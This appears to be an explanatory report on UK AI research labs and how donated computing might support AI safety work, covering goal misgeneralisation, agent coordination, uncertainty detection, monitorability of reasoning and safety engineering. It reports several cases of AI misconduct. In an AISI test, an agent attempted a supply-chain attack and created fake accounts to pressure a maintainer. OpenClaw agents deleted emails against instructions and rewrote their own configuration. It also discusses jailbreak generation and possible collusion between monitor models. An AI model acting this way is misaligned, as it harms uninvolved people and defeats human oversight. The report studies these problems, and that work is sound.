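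Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model of 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^12), or about 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which takes roughly 117,000 H100-hours. Meta used more than ten times that for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, partly because it trained on almost four times as much text. Pretraining lets researchers control everything a model learns. They can, for example, leave dangerous biology out of the text and check whether the finished model lacks that knowledge.

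Nearly all these figures understate the cost of a research project because they cover only successful final runs. DeepSeek said its total for V3 left out earlier research and trial experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than the final training of released models. A group planning one pretraining run might sensibly budget two or three times the cost of that run.

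A grant of $300,000 buys about 109,000 H100-hours, which is enough for thousands of small fine-tuning runs or two projects on the scale of Gemma Scope, but not enough to repeat R1's training. A laboratory with $5 million a year could run R1-scale reinforcement learning about 12 times. It could instead pretrain one model like the smallest Llama 3.1, which would use four-fifths of the money.

Donated GPUs may not be the cheapest way to run existing models. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) describes how GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens from AI services plunged because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A commercial service keeps its chips busy by combining requests from many customers, which a single research group can rarely do. A group that needs only a model's answers, for example to repeat agent tests many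 times, might get more of them from $10,000 of credit with a commercial service than from $10,000 of GPU time.

Fine-tuning, interpretability and moderate reinforcement learning could therefore become routine for groups that now have to ration them. If the organisers made large awards, researchers could also pretrain models of several billion parameters a few times a year. The donation would still be too small for building a frontier model. Even training the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, would use the whole country's allowance for 20 months. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. At October's prices, the donation would take about 19 years to cover that much computing. Experiments on how the most capable models acquire their behaviour during training will still depend on the companies that train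 them.

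## The Oxford-led BOLD laboratory

BOLD joins five existing university research groups into one laboratory. The groups study how AI systems can keep learning as their tasks change, and how they can work with people and one another. In June 2026, UKRI announced that BOLD and SOFAIR would share up to £60 million over six years. It had planned to fund a single laboratory with £40 million.

UKRI initially promised each laboratory about £8 million and made the rest of this money depend on an assessment in autumn 2026, which has no known result yet. Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* gives BOLD's share as £30 million, but that is the maximum. A University of Oxford job advertisement for BOLD's senior researchers divides it into the initial £8 million and a possible £22 million. The jobs last only 12 months, perhaps because the later money isn't guaranteed.

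BOLD's founding director is Jakob Foerster, an associate professor of engineering science at Oxford. His group, FLAIR, studies how several AI agents learn together. WhiRL is Shimon Whiteson's group in Oxford's computer science department. UCL contributes LASP and DARK, where Tim Rocktäschel works on open-ended learning. AIRL is Antoine Cully's robotics group at Imperial. The academic leads intend to run the groups as a single organisation, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026). They plan to add 12 senior fellows and 18 doctoral students in the first phase, and the job advertisement puts the total at more than 80 researchers.

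The laboratory has three research programmes:

- **Beyond backpropagation** looks for new ways to train AI. Backpropagation is the standard method for working out how much each of a model's parameters contributed to an error. BOLD hopes to find alternatives that need less computing, memory and energy.
- **Human-centric learning and discovery** trains AI systems to work with people, for example as "co-scientists" that suggest and test hypotheses.
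- **Embodied learning** concerns robots that have to adapt with little data and a small onboard computer.

None of these is a safety programme by name, although BOLD's stated aim includes systems that operate safely in the real world. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* likewise emphasised efficient learning and practical use in workplaces and public services. At the launch in September, Jim Naismith, who heads Oxford's science division, said BOLD would seek "high risk, high reward breakthroughs outside the current LLM approach". LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and most AI agents, the subject of Nvidia's pledge, currently run on them. Naismith also said BOLD would keep "the human in the loop", meaning that a person guides or corrects the system as it works.

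BOLD had other sources of computing before October. The job advertisement mentions 3 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI over the first 18 months. That would keep about 230 GPUs running throughout and would cost roughly $8 million to rent at October's H100 price. The University of Oxford's account of the launch already lists Nvidia as a collaborator, along with Iconic, Nscale, Era4 and Nvidia's competitor AMD. AMD has signed a memorandum of understanding that could bring BOLD up to £5 million of support in its first 18 months, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*. AMD's chips use different software from Nvidia's, so this arrangement should make BOLD less dependent on Nvidia's tools.

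BOLD's leaders want the equivalent of 5,000 H100s from industry and government combined. At October prices, Nvidia's entire pledge would keep fewer than half that many running, so BOLD will need other donors however Nvidia divides its computing.

### Open-ended learning

In open-ended learning, an AI system keeps generating new tasks or solutions, with no endpoint. The usual inspiration is biological evolution, which produced eyes and wings without aiming for either. Most AI training instead has a fixed target. A developer collects examples or tasks, chooses how to score the model, and stops when the score is good enough.

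A common definition of open-endedness comes from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), which Rocktäschel co-wrote. A system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The output is novel if, were the observer to stop learning, the system would always go on to produce something harder for them to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of it helps the observer better predict what comes next.

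Static on a television screen isn't open-ended, because nobody gets better at predicting it. A program that repeats the same thousand puzzles isn't open-ended either, since an observer who has seen them all will find nothing new. The definition requires the novelty to continue forever, so existing systems at best approximate it.

### Choosing tasks by regret

A good practical example is unsupervised environment design, a form of reinforcement learning that BOLD's members helped to develop. A program proposes training environments, and an agent learns in them. The hard part is choosing the environments. If the program picks them at random, the agent wastes time on tasks it has already mastered, but picking those where the agent does worst favours impossible tasks, from which it learns nothing.

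In 2020, Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed choosing environments by regret instead:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

The return is the total reward that an agent can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here θ is the environment, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and V is the expected return. The maximum is over every possible policy π′.

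Suppose a simulated mouse is looking for cheese in a maze. The cheese is worth 1, and this value shrinks by 5% with every step, so reaching it in 10 steps gives a return of 0.95^10, or about 0.60. The program has four mazes to choose from:

| Maze | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cheese 4 steps away, and the mouse goes straight to it | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| B: cheese 6 steps away, but the mouse takes 10 steps | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
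| C: cheese 10 steps away, and the mouse finds it by the shortest route in a quarter of attempts | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| D: cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program selects C, which is difficult but solvable. If it chose the maze with the lowest return, it would select D, where the mouse can't succeed whatever it does. Regret is zero in D, as in A, because no other policy would do better. Once the mouse has mastered C, the regret there falls to zero and the program moves on to B or a new maze. The tasks therefore become harder as the mouse improves, without anyone planning the sequence. Ideally, training ends with a policy whose largest regret in any maze is as small as possible, which researchers call minimax regret.

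One widely used version, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a stock of mazes with high regret. Foerster and Rocktäschel helped develop it in 2021. At each stage, the program either tests the agent on a new batch of mazes, without training it, to estimate their regret, or trains the agent on mazes from the stock and updates their estimates. Mazes with low regret are dropped. A 2022 method called ACCEL also makes small random changes to mazes in the stock, because a slightly altered version of a useful maze is often useful too.

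In most real tasks, nobody knows the best achievable return. The program can estimate it from the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that environment, or train a second agent and use its score. The agent's own record can be badly misleading, though. If the mouse has never found the cheese in maze C, its highest return there is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero and the program discards C as if it were D.

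Regret can also stay high when there is nothing left to learn. If the mouse can't see whether the cheese is to its left or right, it will sometimes guess wrong however long it trains, and the program may keep giving it that maze. Beukman, Foerster and others worked on this problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024).

### Whether the agent learns the right goal

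In goal misgeneralisation, an agent can be very capable in a new situation but still do the wrong thing, because it learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) examined whether choosing training environments by regret prevents this. The study tests methods that BOLD's leaders helped to create. Some of the researchers were at Oxford and UCL, but it was not a BOLD study.

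In their main example, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner of the maze, so a mouse that has learned to go to the corner looks as though it has learned to find cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else in one of every 1,000 training mazes, and returns range from 0 to 1, ignoring the cheese lowers the mouse's average return by at most 0.001. Ordinary training may never correct such a small loss. But regret is high in those unusual mazes, so a program that selects mazes by regret will keep giving them to the mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that in the ideal case, where training makes the agent's largest regret very small, the agent will also do nearly as well as possible on any other mixture of the same mazes.

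The experimental results were less clear-cut. The researchers varied the share of unusual mazes from one in 100,000 to one in ten and tested each mouse on 256 mazes in which the cheese was usually away from the corner. With randomly chosen mazes, about 10% had to be unusual before the mouse learned the right goal. All the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The best combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, performed well in all three of their tasks even when only one maze in 100,000 was unusual.

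The researchers could make that exact calculation only because a standard algorithm could solve each small maze. In a more complicated task, where the mouse collected keys to open chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random selection. The mouse rarely did well by chance in the unusual mazes, so the program underestimated what was achievable in them.

The proof also assumes that the designers can generate the unusual situations and score them correctly. Both assumptions are realistic for cheese in a maze, but much less so for an agent that handles a company's email, where often nobody has written a rule for the unusual cases.

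### Agents that have never met

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues), published by BOLD in November 2026, tested whether language-model agents from different developers could cooperate without practising together or agreeing on a plan. Such agents increasingly meet in ordinary work, for example when several models write parts of the same program. An agent might pass its own developer's tests and still fail when paired with another developer's agent.

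One of their tests is a game called Cat & Dog. Alice can see whether a cat or a dog is behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. The pair get 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and guarantees the pair a total of 5 points. Either player can instead end the game, and the pair then get a point or less.

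If Bob always guesses, and interprets the light as Alice intended with probability p, signalling earns 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, points on average. This is more than the certain 5 points only if p is above 75%. For two strangers, p is about 50%, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many leading models didn't. As Alice, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently preferable, then chose "light on" for cat. As Bob, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 treated dog as the natural meaning. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of its turns as Alice, but in only about 5% when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy of itself. It usually switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

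Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played almost perfectly, while a much larger Qwen model did badly. GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates on seven of nine simple tasks. These models were about a year old when the study came out, but the researchers also tested some newer ones. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer. Models have evidently not improved steadily at this skill as they have become more capable in general.

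Hayler and colleagues had more success when they gave all the agents the same short statement of general principles for cooperation. The agents then consistently removed the wall and took the 5 points. A program could also write such principles, sometimes better than the researchers could. But for this approach to work, competing developers would have to adopt the same text. Each pair of models in the main comparison also played only ten games, which is enough to reveal a large problem but not to rank the models precisely.

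The researchers paired different models turn by turn only in Cat & Dog because doing so in all nine tasks was too expensive. Most of the leading models in the study are closed, so a larger version would need usage credit from their developers as well as Nvidia's GPUs.

Cooperation with people is harder to test because human volunteers are slow and expensive, and no two groups play alike. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), a study from Foerster's group and others, introduced artificial stand-ins for human players of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. The researchers trained the stand-ins on a large collection of human games. Other teams can test how well their own AI players cooperate with these stand-ins.

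Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 of the human games, to encourage methods that learn about people from little data. They kept the stand-ins on their own system so that every team would face the same fair test. The test is cheap to run and repeatable, but Hanabi leaves out much of what can go wrong between people and agents at work, such as a tired manager approving an agent's plan without reading it.

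### Whether this is safety research

The work can be considered safety research because nobody can list in advance all the situations in which an agent might misbehave, and open-ended methods can search for them automatically. The regret-based program did this when it found the rare mazes that exposed a mouse with the wrong goal. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that Foerster and Rocktäschel helped develop, applies a similar idea to language models by generating varied prompts that cause a model to give harmful answers. Its success rate was above 90% on every model the researchers tested, and developers can use the prompts to train the model to refuse. The cooperation studies also look for failures that appear only when an agent has a partner.

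In *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) accepted that these methods can make AI more robust, but argued that a system that keeps changing may still fail in ways its earlier tests didn't cover. They were also unconvinced that agents that cooperate in a controlled setting will behave well elsewhere.

Better cooperation could even weaken some safeguards. Two delivery robots could pass in a corridor more easily if they were good at guessing each other's intentions and working together without an explicit agreement. But if one model monitors another, as Huang recommends, the same skill might help them collude. This worry is speculative for current models, which play Cat & Dog badly, but it is a reason to test for collusion when training agents to cooperate.

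The main objection is that open-ended learning makes AI more capable. Rocktäschel and his co-authors said so in the title of their 2024 paper, and they regard superhuman AI as a goal worth pursuing. An agent that copes with unfamiliar mazes is more useful whether or not it is safer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues warned that improving an agent's abilities in new situations without also securing its goal could make matters worse, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. BOLD also intends to publish its training software and model weights, which will help other safety researchers check its work but will also give everyone access to any gains in capability.

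One reply is that safety and capability are hard to separate here. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* argues that the right safety measures may depend on how a system works, so researchers should develop the system and its safety measures together. Huang made a similar argument when he announced the pledge, saying that "AI capability and safety must advance together" (Times of Oman). This is a good reason to have safety researchers inside a laboratory like BOLD, but a weak reason to count all its work as safety research, since almost any work on AI could qualify on the same grounds.

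The other objection is that open-ended systems are hard to predict and control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman raised this early on in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), asking whether people could control such systems' creativity without losing its benefits. Sheth and colleagues pointed out that unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness. If a system keeps producing things that are harder to predict, passing a safety test today is weak evidence about what it will produce next year.

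The 2026 version of their paper describes two incidents involving OpenClaw, a popular AI agent. In one, the agent was working through a user's inbox when its software condensed its memory to save space, which removed an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then began deleting emails, and the user could not stop it remotely. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Neither agent was fully open-ended, but both incidents show how an agent that runs for a long time can lose or rewrite the rules meant to control it.

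Sheth and colleagues also expect open-ended experiments to be hard to reproduce, because small early differences can lead to very different results. That could be a problem for BOLD, since reproducible evaluations are among the intended uses of Nvidia's computing. The experiments can also require a lot of computing. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that looks for new algorithms, needed about a million attempts to find a useful method for packing items into boxes.

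These warnings apply less to unsupervised environment design than to some of BOLD's other plans. The agent's goal of finding the cheese stays the same as the mazes change, and researchers can stop the training and test the finished agent. A "co-scientist" that chose its own questions and continued learning after release would be much closer to what Sheth and colleagues had in mind. They don't oppose building such systems, but they recommend keeping them in sealed environments at first, limiting how much they can change from one step to the next, and repeating safety tests throughout their use.

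Whether BOLD's work counts as safety research therefore depends on the project. A useful test is whether the project would still be worth doing if it made agents no more capable. The experiments on goal misgeneralisation pass, as does the study of how agents fail to cooperate. A replacement for backpropagation that needs less computing would fail, though it might be valuable for other reasons. Training robots to adapt to unfamiliar surroundings is a borderline case. It could prevent accidents, but whoever allocates Nvidia's computing should ask the researchers to measure accidents as well as the robots' success at their tasks.

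## SOFAIR at UCL and safety engineering at Imperial College

SOFAIR, the other laboratory in the government's June award, plans to build open-source AI models that run on widely available hardware. UCL leads it, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners. Its director, David Barber, also runs the Gen AI Hub, a publicly funded network of university and industry researchers that dates from 2024. Niven reports in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that many of the Hub's members are joining SOFAIR.

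When UKRI announced the laboratory on 23 June 2026, it gave no start date. UKRI set aside £2 million for each of the two laboratories to support at least ten doctoral students. SOFAIR was still recruiting its first researchers when Oxford announced that Yarin Gal, Mark van der Wilk, Michael Bronstein and Michael Wooldridge would take part. SOFAIR's plans and its members' earlier papers are therefore the best guide to what it will do.

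Like BOLD, SOFAIR had a source of computing before October. The June award included access to computing worth tens of millions of pounds for the two laboratories, according to Computer Weekly.

The research programme covers architectures, training methods and the systems that spread a model's work across many machines. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI* lists three weaknesses of current models that SOFAIR wants to address: unreliable reasoning, poor estimates of their own uncertainty, and decisions that are hard to explain. The laboratory is also developing a "frontier" model that handles text and other kinds of data, which it will use to test its ideas. That is ambitious, since a single training run like DeepSeek-V3's would cost most of SOFAIR's initial £8 million. Even with free computing, the laboratory will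 probably have to test most new designs at a small scale.

SOFAIR's case for a share of Nvidia's computing depends on whether open models with new architectures would make AI agents safer. UKRI, Oxford and Edinburgh did not describe SOFAIR as a safety laboratory.

### What the transformer costs

A model's architecture defines what each layer calculates and how information passes between layers. Training sets the parameters but doesn't change the architecture. Most leading language models use some version of the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017.

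The transformer's central operation is attention. For each token, the model compares it with every earlier token, gives each of those a weight, and mixes in their information according to the weights. In "the robot dropped the cup because it was slippery", attention can give "cup" a large weight when the model processes "it".

These comparisons require a lot of computation in long texts. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons in each attention unit, and a large model has thousands of units. At 10,000 tokens that is 50 million comparisons per unit, and at 100,000 tokens it is 5 billion. Agents often work with long texts, because every file they open and every command they run adds to the record they have to process.

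The model also stores numbers for each earlier token to avoid recalculating them. The version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters stores about 330 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. Its parameters take up another 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a task that long needs at least three. Meta reported that training this model took 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $19 million at October's prices.

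SOFAIR's target hardware includes ordinary consumer computers, according to the University of Edinburgh's *School of Informatics researchers part of new research lab*. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, the same model would still take up 35 gigabytes, too much for most gaming graphics cards. A home computer could keep it in ordinary memory instead, but would have to read all 35 gigabytes to produce each token. If the memory delivered 100 gigabytes a second, the model would write about three tokens a second, which is too slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens per task. Small transformers already run well on laptops, so SOFAIR's challenge is to get the abilities of a large model on a machine with little memory.

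### Alternatives to attention

SOFAIR has not announced a specific design, but according to Oxford's description, it will draw partly on how the human brain integrates different kinds of thinking. Existing alternatives give some idea of the possible savings and how much ability is lost to achieve them.

One family of models replaces the growing store of past tokens with a summary of fixed size. After each token, the model updates the summary:

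new summary = *a* × old summary + *b* × new token

The work per token then stays the same however long the text becomes. If *a* is always 0.9, however, a token's contribution shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size after another 50 tokens. Mamba, a 2023 architecture, calculates *a* and *b* afresh from each token, so a trained model can keep a name for a long time while letting filler words fade. But a fixed-size summary can't hold everything. To find one number in a long telephone list, a transformer can look back at the list, whereas a Mamba model needs to have kept that entry in its summary.

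In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia and several universities measured this trade-off by training 8-billion-parameter models with different architectures on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying or recalling details from the text. A hybrid, with attention in only about 7% of its layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average. The researchers predicted it could generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer.

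Nvidia has since used hybrids in its own Nemotron models, so SOFAIR must offer more than a cheaper transformer to stand out. But few universities can afford such comparisons, because each design needs its own model, trained from scratch on the same data. One run of that size would cost about $330,000 at October's prices.

### Detecting when a model is guessing

Barber named inaccurate answers as a basic problem with current AI systems when UKRI announced the laboratory. Gal's group at Oxford had already worked on detecting them. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal proposed a measure called semantic entropy, which estimates how much a model's answer would vary in meaning if someone asked the question again. The method has three steps:

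1. The researchers ask the model the same question about ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second language model compares the answers. If two answers each imply the other, they go in the same group.
3. The researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out they are.

In the simplest version, *p* is the share of answers in each group, and the formula is:

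entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Suppose someone asks a model ten times who designed a bridge, and it words every answer differently. If nine answers name the same engineer and one names another, the entropy is 0.33. If the answers split four, three, two and one among four engineers, the entropy is 1.28, and the model is probably guessing. The results differ because the measure groups answers by meaning. Comparing the exact wording would give 2.30 in both cases, because each sentence would count as a separate answer.

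Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, including general knowledge, biology and mathematical word problems. They scored each method by how often it rated a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over the 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy based on wording scored 0.69, and a method that asked the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70.

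That is a worthwhile improvement, but the method would still miss many errors. It also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, for example because its training data contained the same mistake. All six models were open-weight models from 2023, much weaker than those people use now.

Another drawback is that asking ten times takes about ten times as much computing. Later in 2024, Kossen, Gal and others trained small programs called probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal numbers while it wrote a single answer. The probes were less accurate than repeated sampling but added almost no computing. They need access to those internal numbers, so outsiders can normally use them only on open-weight models.

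An AI agent's software could use a measure like this to decide when to stop and ask a person before acting, for example when ten attempts to plan the next step produce four different plans. But it is much harder to tell whether two sequences of computer commands would have the same effect than whether two sentences name the same engineer.

### How new architectures could affect safety

If SOFAIR releases its training data and software as well as the model's parameters, researchers can check whether an agent's unwanted behavior came from particular examples and, if so, remove them and retrain the model. They can't do this with closed models, or with most open-weight ones, whose developers publish the parameters but not the data.

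Studies of open models are also easier to repeat, because a downloaded copy stays the same, while a company can change or withdraw a closed model during testing. Faster models would help too. If a new design generated text eight times as fast, an evaluation that now takes 8,000 GPU-hours would take about 1,000, and smaller groups would have enough computing time to check each other's results.

The main risk is that existing safety methods won't work on a new architecture. Repeated sampling would carry over easily because it uses only the model's answers, but researchers would have to retrain the probes. Tools that trace which words a model attends to would not work on a model without attention.

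The evidence so far is fairly encouraging. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three kinds of interpretability method, all designed for transformers, on Mamba and another architecture with a fixed-size memory. They used one to steer a model's behaviour by changing its internal numbers, another to track its developing predictions layer by layer, and the third to look for correct answers inside models they had trained to give false ones. Most of the methods worked, but both architectures still process text in layers, somewhat as a transformer does, and the methods might work less well on a more radical design.

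Hidden reasoning is a more serious concern. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing each token. For a long calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. People and monitoring software can read this text, which sometimes reveals that an agent plans to break a rule. A model that could repeat its internal calculations as often as necessary might solve the same problem without writing anything down. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that such architectures could take away a useful way of monitoring AI. SOFAIR hasn't said it will build one, but the search for new kinds of machine thinking could lead to one. It would be sensible to measure how much of a new model's reasoning people can read, alongside its speed and accuracy.

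Results from an unusual model may also have little bearing on the agents people use. If SOFAIR found that its own model rarely disobeyed instructions, researchers would still have to find out whether the architecture or the training data was responsible before recommending either to other developers. Anyone who downloads an open model can try to remove its safeguards, and this problem is more pressing if the model runs on a home computer.

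SOFAIR could therefore contribute most to safety by training models that differ only in architecture and running the same safety tests on each. That would show which safety methods carry over from one architecture to another, and it would need the kind of computing Nvidia has promised.

### Imperial's part of the pledge

Imperial will focus on safety engineering and robotics, according to Nvidia's statement reported by Times of Oman. The college doesn't appear to have named the projects or departments that will benefit yet.

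Several of Imperial's existing laboratories are obvious candidates. *Imperial hosts NVIDIA for Robotics Day 2026* (Langley, 2026) describes a visit to some of them by Nvidia's robotics staff on 11 February 2026, eight months before the pledge. Stephen James, who leads the Safe Whole-body Intelligent Robotics Lab, presented ways to teach robots with less data. Antoine Cully, whose group also belongs to BOLD, works on robots that keep operating after they are damaged. Edward Johns's Robot Learning Lab trains robots mostly on simulated data, so that a person can teach them a new task with one demonstration.

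Narayan co-chaired a discussion of AI-powered robots when Nvidia returned to Imperial on 9 June, according to Imperial College London's *Imperial hosts UK Physical AI & Robotics Roundtable with NVIDIA*. These contacts may explain why the pledge names the college, but they don't show which groups will get computing. Some of it could also go to work unrelated to robots. Imperial lists AI safety and evaluations among its research themes, and aims to keep AI systems interpretable and controllable.

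### Safety engineering for a robot that learns

Safety engineering is the practice of working out how a system could cause harm and then designing it so that the harm is unlikely. It is well established for aircraft and factory machines. A learning robot, such as one that delivers medicine in a hospital, is harder to make safe because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, and further training can change that behaviour after engineers have approved it.

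Engineers start with a **hazard analysis**. They list the ways the robot could cause harm, estimate how severe and likely each one is, and write requirements to reduce the risk. This robot might hit a patient at a blind corner, block a fire exit or take medicine to the wrong ward. The first hazard could lead to a speed limit near corners. The engineers also use the list to decide what to measure during training.

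The next step is to put **constraints on learning**. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns whatever policy earns the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers also define a cost, such as the number of near-collisions, and set a limit on it:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ *d*

Suppose the robot can use two routes, and the engineers allow two near-collisions per 100 trips:

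| Route | Reward per trip | Near-collisions per 100 trips |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 10 | 5 |
| Back corridor | 6 | 1 |

Without the limit, the robot would always use the main corridor. With it, the best policy is to use the main corridor for a quarter of trips and the back corridor for the rest. That gives exactly two near-collisions per 100 trips and an average reward of 7.

A common way to find such a policy is to deduct a penalty from the robot's score for each near-collision and adjust the penalty during training. The software raises the penalty when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot is well within the limit. Here, a penalty of 100 points makes both routes worth 5 points per trip. With a smaller penalty the robot would choose the main corridor, and with a larger one the back corridor. The engineers therefore have to decide only how many near-collisions are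 acceptable, which is easier to justify than a guess at how many points to deduct for each one.

The limit applies to an average, however, so the robot could satisfy it even if nearly all its near-collisions happened on one crowded ward. It may also exceed the limit many times while learning, which is a good reason to do the early training in simulation.

**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in some range. Suppose part of the robot's controller sets its speed in metres per second to 0.5 × distance − 0.4, where the distance is to the nearest person in metres. If the sensor reads 1 metre and could be wrong by 10 centimetres either way, the true distance is between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, and the formula gives speeds between 0.05 and 0.15 metres per second. This proves that the formula gives a speed below 0.2 metres per second for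 every distance in that range, whereas a test would check only a few distances.

Real controllers may contain thousands or millions of such calculations. Simple bounds loosen with each layer until they can't prove anything useful, and exact methods can take too long to be useful. Alessio Lomuscio's group at Imperial has built software that makes these proofs practical for some networks, but large language models are still far beyond exact methods of this kind. These proofs also cover only the requirements that engineers wrote down.

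**Run-time limits** are a last defence, in which a simple, separate controller monitors the robot and overrides it if necessary. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 metres a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop. Safety standards for factory robots commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. In 0.4 seconds, the person covers 64 centimetres and the robot moves about 13, so the controller should brake whenever anyone comes within 77 centimetres. The rule works whatever the robot has learned, provided the sensors detect the person, but the robot will keep stopping in a busy corridor.

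Engineers can apply the same kinds of safeguards to software agents. For example, they might list the harms a coding agent could cause, penalise it during training for trying to delete files, and run it in an environment that blocks access to the payroll system. This overlap is probably why an Nvidia programme on AI agents includes robotics.

Donated GPUs would be most useful for simulation. To show with 95% confidence that a robot collides on fewer than one in 10,000 trips, researchers need about 30,000 trips without a collision. At five minutes per trip, one real robot would have to drive continuously for 104 days. Simulating 4,000 robots at once at normal speed would take about 40 minutes. However, the result would hold only for the simulated hospital, and real patients may behave in ways the simulation's designers didn't think of.

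### Earlier studies at Imperial

Several Imperial groups had published relevant research before October, without the donated computing. In 2023, Goodall and Belardinelli proposed a form of run-time limit for situations where engineers can't write a simple braking rule. Their software learns to predict what will happen next. Before the agent acts, the software simulates many possible futures, and if too many of them break a safety rule, a cautious backup policy takes over. The method did better than other safety-focused methods on a set of Atari games, which are much simpler than a hospital.

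This approach can use a lot of computing. By a standard statistical bound, estimating the probability of a violation to within 10 percentage points, with 99% confidence, takes about 265 simulated futures, and estimating it to within one percentage point takes about 26,500. A robot would have to finish these calculations before its next movement, so more computing in a distant data centre would help with training and testing but not necessarily when the robot is operating.

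Cully's group has also studied damage to robots, another source of accidents. Also in 2023, Allard and colleagues gave a six-legged robot a large collection of movements that it had learned in simulation, with complicated movements built from simple ones. After a leg was damaged, the robot tried different movements and used the results to choose the next. In the hardest versions of a maze task, it needed 20% fewer actions than the best competing methods in simulation and 43% fewer in the physical world. It also had 78% fewer complete failures. The study measured how reliably the robot reached its destination, but not whether it endangered anyone on the way.

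Research on faster robot learning could make safety engineering harder. In 2025, Dreczkowski, Johns and colleagues taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks with less than 24 hours of human demonstration, using as little as one demonstration per task. They split each task into two stages, moving into position and then handling the object, and reused the most relevant demonstration for each stage. With fewer than ten demonstrations per task, this method was about ten times as efficient as learning the whole movement at once. Even if hazard analysis took only one hour per task, checking all the tasks would take more than 40 times as long as teaching them.

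## Testing AI agents for unwanted behaviour

Tests of how an agent will behave, rather than what it can do, are still at an early stage, according to UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. AISI has documented one of its own tests in unusual detail. It built the test in 2026, without Nvidia's donation, after an agent attacked real people during one of the institute's experiments.

### The July 2026 incident

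AISI measures hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent tries to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems during one of these challenges. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run the challenge 122 times across several models, and in ten runs an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

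In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people would install. It submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer, who had no connection with the test, rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

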